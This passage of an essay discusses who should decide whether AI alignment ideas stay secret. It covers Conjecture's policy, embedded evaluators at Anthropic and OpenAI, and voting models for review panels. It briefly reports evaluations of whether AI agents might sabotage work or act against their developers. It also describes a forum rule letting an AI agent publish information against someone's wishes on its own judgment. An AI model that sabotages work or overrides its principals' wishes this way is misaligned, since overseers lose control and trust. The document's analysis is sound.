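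Conjecture could at least decide what its staff released. Leahy said the company would not publish its models by default, but might release particular ones after consulting outside alignment researchers. He saw this as a stricter version of the judgement EleutherAI had used, while the critics saw a reversal. The public evidence fits both descriptions, because nobody outside EleutherAI can tell how much it held back.

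### Anthropic, Orthogonal and other groups

Most of what is known about Anthropic's approach to publication comes from a brief staff statement that a LessWrong commenter quoted. Anthropic does not consider any research area automatically safe to publish. It weighs the expected safety benefit of each release against the risk of accelerating capabilities, and it has a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The commenter said this procedure did not seem to be public, unlike parts of Conjecture's policy.

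The statement gives Anthropic's test, which resembles the comparison Hobbhahn and Chan recommended for interpretability research. It does not explain who carries out the review, how large a risk would stop a paper, or whether the review has ever stopped one. Conjecture, by contrast, published detailed rules about who must agree but little about how they should judge an idea.

The same commenter thought, from hearsay, that OpenAI did something similar without a written policy, and had heard that the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's former research centre at Oxford, was once developing one.

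Orthogonal is the clearest sign that Conjecture's policy influenced another alignment group. Tamsin Leake founded the organisation, which studies the theory of agents and their goals, and announced it in April 2023 in a post that links to the policy. The forum copy of the policy lists about two dozen posts and comments that link to it, counting cross-posts, and Leake's is the only one that announces a new organisation. Leake later advised publishing almost nothing, so Orthogonal probably took secrecy seriously. But the link does not show whether Orthogonal adopted Conjecture's rules, wrote its own, or simply recommended the document.

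METR's written rules are better documented, although they mainly protect other companies' secrets. Its account of how it handles confidential information appeared in February 2026, more than three years after Conjecture's. Conjecture had hoped its imperfect draft would lead others to write better versions. No alignment organisation seems to have published an equally full policy for its own ideas in between, though some may have written one privately.

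### Alignment findings that labs may be keeping

By 2026, people were worried about secrecy at the frontier labs as well as at small alignment groups. On 27 May, Tan (2026) wrote in *Notes* that he suspected labs of holding alignment findings they could not publish, and he gave one possible example. Anthropic had recently published a post on how it shapes Claude's motivations. Tan found it very short on detail and wondered whether the reason was secrets about post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into a useful assistant. He called the missing research a huge gap that people needed to address.

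Tan offered this as a guess, and a company may publish a short post for many reasons. Part of the guess now has support from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), which acknowledged that the company cannot publicly share all the information relevant to its safety work. Some could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. Anthropic therefore withholds safety-relevant information about training, but there is no documentation of whether this includes finished alignment methods that other researchers could use, as Tan suspects.

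Withholding a training method may slow down less careful developers, and it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. Either of Anthropic's reasons would leave the same gap in a published report, so readers cannot tell which one applied. Conjecture tried to avoid part of this problem by not applying its policy to information that would only damage its reputation.

The gap is particularly awkward for alignment researchers outside the labs. Tan argued in November 2025 that they could have the most influence by working out general principles and ready-made methods that labs could easily adopt. That is harder when they don't know how the labs train their models. They may spend months on something a lab has already solved, or develop a method that doesn't fit the way the lab works.

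### What embedded evaluators may publish

One response is to let a few outsiders see the confidential material and report on it. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had received access similar to its own staff's, with company equipment and a workspace. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to assess its work from inside. The table compares these terms with those of the outside review Conjecture planned.

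| | Conjecture's outside reviewers | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who they are | None confirmed | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they do | Vote on whether to publish a project | Publish their own risk assessments | Publish their own findings within an agreed scope |
| What the company can do | Keep the project secret or private | Require redactions, but not veto a report | Redact confidential information and request delays |

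Conjecture would have asked outsiders whether an idea was safe to release. At Anthropic and OpenAI, outsiders judge the risks, but the company decides which details are too sensitive. The METR arrangement therefore tests whether someone can publish useful conclusions from secret evidence, rather than serving as a private review of infohazards.

Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasised that Anthropic could not block METR's conclusions. This is an improvement on METR's position a few years before, when it said that non-disclosure agreements covered its work with AI developers and that it lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Anthropic said it was also working with other evaluators, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

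METR had been testing these terms for most of the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. The companies let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. METR stated that, except in cases the report identified, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

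In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work. METR read the unredacted version and commented on the redactions Anthropic had made for the public. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR used a version of the company's report containing five passages withheld from the public, and it tried to mark where confidential evidence had influenced its conclusions.

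The redactions were much heavier in METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the key evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It included a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

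The difference between the spring and November reports is probably due to their subjects. Evidence about how quickly a lab is improving its models, and how, is close to a capabilities insight. Anthropic explained its redactions this way, but a company protecting its commercial advantage would have removed much the same material.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree. When EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported on the arrangement, Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access, but outsiders cannot repeat a test that depends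 on redacted evidence.

Even so, the public learned how close Anthropic thought AI was to doubling the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. Using private figures, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

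METR also publicly disagreed with its host, Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It described every redaction that mattered to this conclusion. The right to disclose redactions would be the easiest feature for alignment organisations to copy. A group that withholds an idea could let a trusted outsider confirm that the idea exists and was withheld for safety reasons.

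OpenAI has less of a record. It has supported independent tests of its models before release since GPT-4 and lets outside laboratories use their own methods, but the embedded assessors have a broader role, and their agreements were only a few weeks old in early December. The agreements are distinctive in giving OpenAI the right to request delays. A short delay could give the company time to fix a problem before others exploit it, as in software disclosure, but a long one could keep a warning from the public until after a model's release. The length of the delays OpenAI may request will matter more than its right to request them.

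## Who should decide

Even researchers who accept that some ideas should stay private disagree about who should decide which ones. An author could decide alone, or leave the decision to a coordinator, the whole team or an outside panel. A forum's moderators can also take down a post, and a frontier lab or a government may claim the right to judge an idea.

The table rates these candidates on how well they know what the leading labs already do, what they might gain from the answer, how fast they can give it, and whether anyone can hold them responsible when the decision is secret. The ratings are rough and vary from case to case.

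| Decider | Knowledge of the frontier | Conflict of interest | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Usually poor outside the labs | Wants credit or fears blame | Immediate | None without a record |
| Coordinator | Depends on one person | Loyal to the organisation | Hours or days | Weak, since few people see the evidence |
| Whole team | Good on its own subject | Attached to its own result | Days, and slower as it grows | Members check one another |
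| Outside panel | Good if members follow current practice | Possible ties to labs | Weeks or months | Members can object, but the public cannot check |
| Forum moderators | Limited | Want an open, reputable forum | Hours, but usually after posting | Users can notice a missing post |
| Frontier lab | Best | Would profit from the idea | Fast if it wants to be | Weak outside the company |
| Government | Good in a few areas, such as codebreaking | May want a national advantage | Usually slow | Courts and legislators, if they learn of it |

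### The author

An author knows the idea best, can decide at once and does not have to reveal it to anyone. But many authors know too little about the field to predict what others would do with the idea. *The Security Mindset, S-Risk and Publishing Prosaic Alignment Research* suggested that authors compare how many people would use a result for safety and for capabilities, how much progress each group would make, and how much that progress would matter. Its writer thought the comparison would take a few minutes and show whether to ask somebody more experienced.

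The writer later added a note withdrawing much of this advice, saying they had been too new to the field to judge which research was dangerous, and that their determination never to help capabilities, even slightly, had slowed their own progress. Neel Nanda had objected that the questions were ridiculously hard and that he struggled to answer them about his own work. Telling newcomers to ask a senior person first can also discourage them from publishing. Nanda said he would publish fewer blog posts if he had to clear each one with someone like Chris Olah, a leading interpretability researcher.

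Inexperienced authors may keep too much to themselves, but a group of authors can share too much. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies cases in which several well-meaning people can each take the same action alone. If each person estimates the action's value with some random error and acts when the estimate is positive, the action is taken whenever the most optimistic person favors it.

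Suppose publishing an idea would do one unit of harm. Nobody who has the idea is selfish or biased towards publishing, but each person independently estimates the harm with an error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of one unit. One person would wrongly publish 16 per cent of the time. If four people have the idea, the chance that at least one publishes is about 50 per cent.

Authors can correct for this without contacting one another by asking what the idea would be worth if everyone else who had it thought it should stay private. Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate of an idea's value should be before someone acts on it, assuming that the true values of ideas vary as much as people's errors in estimating them. With two people, each should act only on estimates above 0.54 standard deviations of that error, and with four, only on estimates above one. An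 author who suspects that three other groups have the same training method should therefore want a clear benefit before posting it.

An author could also treat other people's inaction as evidence, as *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* proposes. That works when everyone knows who could have acted. But in alignment research, silence may just mean nobody else has had the idea.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues doubted whether conformity would have improved history. Their example was Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so he would have lost a vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues answered that people may remember the successes of lone dissenters better than the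 failures, and that a vote could include outsiders. Ellsberg is also a poor model for a researcher deciding whether to publish a new optimiser, since he told citizens what their government was hiding from them.

### Passing on someone else's secret

Authors who ask for advice on an idea also give their advisers the power to publish it. In *Don’t Share Information Exfohazardous on Others’ AI-Risk Models* (December 2023), Thane Ruthenis argued that listeners should keep quiet even if they think the teller's fears are absurd and want to post a rebuttal that explains the idea. Alignment researchers disagree about how AI could go wrong, and the most accurate view may look silly to nearly everyone. If they all repeat whatever seems harmless to them, either the dangerous ideas get out or people stop confiding in anyone who disagrees with them.

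Ruthenis saw that this rule could give cranks too much power. A stranger who insists that birds are an exfohazard should not be able to stop others from mentioning birds. So the rule exempts people who already knew the information or later discovered it through their own research. Telling researchers a secret still doesn't make them more likely to spread it, so they are mostly safe to confide in.

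One commenter thought this was ordinary good manners with any secret. Ruthenis replied that people understand that a personal secret belongs to whoever told it, but may think an exfohazard needs to be kept secret only to the extent that it is dangerous. A listener who sees no danger may then feel free to share it.

Another commenter asked why, if Alice told them about her own research, they should have to keep it quiet because an unrelated person, Bob, thought it dangerous. Ruthenis confirmed that only the teller's opinion counts, and the commenter offered a clearer version of the rule. If someone who thinks an idea is exfohazardous tells a listener about it, the listener must not tell anyone until the listener would otherwise have learned it.

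Suppose Lena tells Omar in March about a way to choose training data and asks him to keep it secret because she thinks it is dangerous. Omar is working on the same problem and would have found the method himself in June, so he must keep it secret until then. If Alice, who sees no danger, describes the same method to him in April, he may talk about it from then on.

The difficulty is that nobody can observe the June date. Omar may overestimate how close he was, particularly if he wants credit for the method. Ruthenis acknowledged that hearing an idea can steer a person's research towards it, so that they rediscover it and wrongly believe they did so independently. The rule also does not stop Omar from using the method in his own work. Another commenter had suggested a similar time limit, under which a listener a week from the discovery would stay silent for a week, but was unsure how well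 people could apply it.

The rule also makes mistakes hard to correct. If Omar thinks Lena is wrong, he cannot ask a third person without telling them the method. Lena can solve this by agreeing at the start on someone he may consult, or on a date to discuss the matter again. Without such an agreement, the most worried person in a chain of confidences can stop anyone who heard the idea only through that chain from sharing it.

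### One coordinator or the whole team

Giving one person the final say stops the most optimistic member of a group from deciding for everyone. It does not much matter who that person is. Bostrom and colleagues tested a rule under which only the tallest member could act. The rule did nearly as well in their five-person model as having everyone raise their threshold for acting, although it did not protect against the tallest member's own errors.

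This is the best argument for a coordinator like Conjecture's, who can also answer quickly and compare projects that other staff cannot see. The objection is that nobody else knows enough to correct the coordinator, which is why critics complained about the power this gave Conjecture's chief executive. Giving a second person full access, as the Lightcone commenter suggested, would reduce the problem if the coordinator could not dismiss that person and staff could appeal to them.

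A team decision draws on several people who understand the work and can challenge one another. But they share a stake in the result, and requiring everyone to agree replaces a bias toward acting with a bias against it. Bostrom and colleagues treat a veto as the mirror image of acting alone, since the most pessimistic person decides for the group. They mention the UN Security Council, where any of five permanent members can block a resolution. A majority vote avoids both extremes, and in their model it came close to the results of someone who knew the true value of every action.

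### Five reviewers and 1,000 ideas

The chance that reviewers clear a harmful idea depends on the voting rule. Suppose each of five reviewers independently misjudges 20 per cent of harmful ideas and 20 per cent of harmless ones. A majority clears a harmful idea when at least three reviewers are wrong, which has a probability of 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵, or 5.8 per cent.

The last two columns show the results of each rule for 1,000 submissions, of which 10 are harmful. In the first row, any one of the five may publish.

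| Who must approve | Harmful ideas cleared | Harmless ideas blocked | Cleared out of 10 harmful | Blocked out of 990 harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 67% | 0.03% | 6.7 | 0.3 |
| One judge | 20% | 20% | 2 | 198 |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 5.8% | 0.6 | 57 |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 26% | 0.07 | 260 |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% | 0.003 | 666 |

A majority vote publishes fewer harmful ideas and withholds fewer harmless ones than a single judge. On average, requiring four votes to publish instead of three blocks about 0.5 more harmful ideas and 203 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if publishing a harmful idea does about 400 times as much damage as withholding a harmless one. Requiring five votes instead of four is worthwhile only if it does more than 6,000 times as much.

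These ratios depend on how many submissions are harmful. Ten in 1,000 is an assumption, though the low success rate of new ideas suggests the true share is small. If 100 in 1,000 were harmful, the ratio needed to justify four votes would fall from about 400 to 36. A panel that sees only ideas with measured gains should therefore use a stricter rule than one that reads every newcomer's draft.

Reviewers' mistakes are correlated because they read the same papers and forums, and those outside the labs all lack the same unpublished results. They may also copy the opinion of whoever speaks first. Nearly anyone would misjudge some ideas, such as a design that looks useless in small experiments but works well in large training runs.

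As a crude model, suppose that on half of all ideas the five reviewers always reach the same verdict, which is wrong 20 per cent of the time, and that on the other half they judge independently. Requiring all five to approve an idea then clears 10 per cent of harmful ideas, instead of the 0.03 per cent it would clear if they always judged independently, and still blocks 44 per cent of harmless ones. A majority vote makes each kind of mistake 13 per cent of the time. Unanimity loses most of its advantage because, on half of the ideas, the other four reviewers only repeat the first one's verdict.

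An organisation would gain more from reviewers with different backgrounds than from additional reviewers who think alike. One might know current training practice, another the idea's safety application, and a third the history of similar ideas. Reviewers should write down their votes before discussing them.

### Outside panels and the meaning of "trusted"

Outside reviewers can correct for a team's attachment to its own result, and other sciences have precedents for this. In the early 2000s, after two studies that some people thought could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for potential misuse and seek outside advice. This had no legal force, but Bostrom and colleagues thought the agreement may have made it harder for one optimistic editor to publish what the others would reject.

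Someone still has to choose the panel. Leake's 2024 post recommended sharing ideas only among "trusted alignment researchers". The critic who had written about the basics of deep learning replied that nobody could define this group in a principled way that did not serve the people defining it. The critic also thought Leake's reasons for excluding AI developers applied to much of science and technology, and suggested discussing which kinds of work people wanted more or less of instead of dividing researchers into good and bad.

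Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, defended Leake's view by arguing that many people want to build powerful AI without first making it safe, so a technique that helps all of them build what they want is likely to do harm. His argument did not depend on anyone's virtue. Someone else said the trusted group meant people who cared at all about the long-term effects of their work. A third person thought the argument about status was a distraction, and that anyone who wanted certain people to get the technology first should defend that directly.

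None of these replies explains how to tell who belongs to the group. Habryka's argument is a reason to restrict a technique, but it doesn't identify who should see it. An organisation could instead consider whether a candidate has kept earlier secrets, owns shares in an AI developer, or will promise not to use the idea. These criteria are less self-serving because people outside the group can meet them and others can check some of the answers.

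Past conduct is still an imperfect guide. When three staff members left Epoch, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, to start a company, some forum members accused them of damaging the trust that lets people share information with such organisations. Others replied that the critics' real complaint was that the new company would speed up AI. The dispute suggests that a panel's terms should cover what members may do after they leave.

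One reader of Leake's post proposed a forum where existing members would vouch for new ones and authors could see who had opened their restricted posts. The software would alert administrators if somebody read unusually many posts or vouched for too many people. A sceptic pointed out that the software wouldn't detect a reader taking screenshots. Authors would still know whom to ask after a leak. But members will probably vouch for people like themselves, which makes shared mistakes more likely.

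Bostrom and colleagues left open who should get a vote. Limiting the vote to people who could carry out the action leaves out those who never developed the ability because they thought the action was wrong, as well as the people who would live with the consequences. A panel on capabilities insights would have a similar problem if it consisted only of people who build AI. But someone who plans to publish regardless of the result has a weak claim to a vote.

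### Forum moderators

Moderators can act within hours, and they can limit a post's audience without settling every question about its content. In March 2020, someone asked LessWrong to delete a post that criticised how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had responded to the coronavirus, calling the post an infohazard. Ben Pace's *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies* explains why he disagreed with the request.

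Pace argued that information can be harmful and still be worth publishing. For example, he sometimes listed his home address on public event pages, which could help burglars but let his friends find him. In biosecurity, he knew of only two kinds of information that people agreed to suppress: designs for pathogens that could kill millions, and weaknesses that adversaries could attack now. If someone posted a pathogen design, he would move the post back to the author's drafts, talk to the author and introduce them to people who had thought about the problem. If the author did not care about the danger, Pace would remove the post from LessWrong, partly because the site ranks highly in search engines.

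Criticism of a public agency was different. Pace's household was using the CDC's advice to decide about shopping and deliveries, and needed to know when to check it. He also thought institutions were most likely to improve during a crisis. He accepted that people who had lost confidence in the CDC might later ignore a quarantine, and that some might die. But he thought honest criticism of important institutions always carries such risks, and that only the threat of an existential catastrophe would justify secrecy.

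Commenters thought Pace had answered the wrong complaint. One said the post contained factual errors and unreasonable criticisms, and had advised people who knew little about the disease to disregard the CDC. This commenter was asking for higher standards of accuracy on the forum rather than predicting an existential catastrophe. Pace also became unsure about one of his examples, in which he said he would remove advice on escaping quarantine, when he realised that people might give it because they distrusted the government.

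His account supports a narrow role for moderators. They can sensibly remove a pathogen design because people widely agree that it is dangerous, but there is no such agreement about most capabilities insights. Moderators also usually see a post only after others have read it, and deleting it can attract more attention. In 2010, Yudkowsky deleted a LessWrong post about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to build it. The idea, known as Roko's basilisk, became famous partly because of the ban.

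Pace wrote that the site's engineers had thought about publishing AI capabilities work in stages, and that he had considered private vetting. Moderators who can return a post to draft, or hide it from everyone without the link, can limit its spread while they ask an expert. This partly answers the objection, if the author learns the reason and can challenge it.

LessWrong's current rules for AI-written posts leave more to the author. Normally a human account must be the main author, but *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* makes an exception for AI agents with little-known information. An agent may submit such information if it has carefully concluded that publishing it would make a good future for humanity substantially more likely, even if somebody wants it kept secret. An agent that is unsure should contact a moderator. A human author who is unsure whether to publish an idea could do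 the same, although the moderators might need outside help to judge it.

### Labs and governments

Frontier labs know best whether an idea is new and would work. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, recommended that labs set up review boards with members from their safety and security teams, and complete a questionnaire about catastrophic risks before publishing research or sharing a model.

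The obvious objection to letting labs decide is that they have their own reasons for publishing or keeping quiet. Publishing attracts investors and talented staff, while secrecy protects a lead. Wasil and colleagues thought that stricter limits on sharing could reduce pressure on the leading labs to hurry, but only if those labs were relatively responsible. Otherwise, secrecy would concentrate power in irresponsible labs.

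A safety team is a better judge than a product team, but it works for the same company. A lab could address this by giving an outsider a vote on its board. This is reasonable for the lab's own research, where the company already has the idea, but it does not help an independent researcher, who would still be telling a lab about the idea.

Only a government can impose one rule on every lab in the country. This matters because voluntary restraint leaves the least cautious lab free to publish. The main objections are that few officials know the latest technical work and that a government may want the advantage for itself, as the NSA might in the 2026 cryptography dispute.

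Suing to suppress a secret can also confirm it. In 1979 the US Department of Energy asked a court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The department's case weakened when it emerged that a students' encyclopedia had already published some of the supposedly secret information. Because the department rarely tried to suppress such material, many people took the lawsuit as a sign that the article was at least partly right.

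But the lawsuit also made the department defend the government's claim before a judge, against opponents who wanted to publish. Private requests to a lab lack this safeguard. A government that wanted to restrict AI research could limit its demands to defined subjects, give its reasons to a court in confidence, and set an end date for each restriction.

### Holding a secret decision to account

Whoever decides, outsiders usually cannot see the evidence behind the decision. *infohazard is a predominantly conflict theoretic concept* argues that people who withhold information also withhold what others would need to check whether the secrecy was justified. Its example is cult leaders who tell their followers that they are not yet ready for some knowledge. The followers cannot tell whether the leader is protecting them or wants control.

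The essay also went through the 33 types of information hazard in Bostrom's 2011 paper and found that 21 involved, or might involve, people with conflicting interests, though the count depends on how its writer read each example. A commenter objected that some knowledge harms a whole group if everyone has it, even when nobody is trying to exploit anyone. A capabilities insight can be this kind of knowledge, so a conflict of interest is a reason to check a decision but does not show that it was wrong.

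Decisions to withhold ideas are easier to check if the decider keeps a private record of those ideas. Wasil and colleagues proposed that labs store unpublished findings in time-stamped private repositories, and an organisation could add each reviewer's vote and any interest they declared. Someone who took no part in the decisions could review a sample every year and publish how many of the decisions they disagreed with, without describing the ideas.

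The auditor would have to allow for how rare harmful ideas are. Under the majority rule in the earlier example, the panel blocks about 67 of the 1,000 submissions, and 57 of those are harmless. An auditor who examined 20 blocked ideas some years later would expect about 17 to have been safe to publish. That alone would not show that the reviewers had been careless or dishonest, because reviewers who are right 80 per cent of the time would produce the same result.
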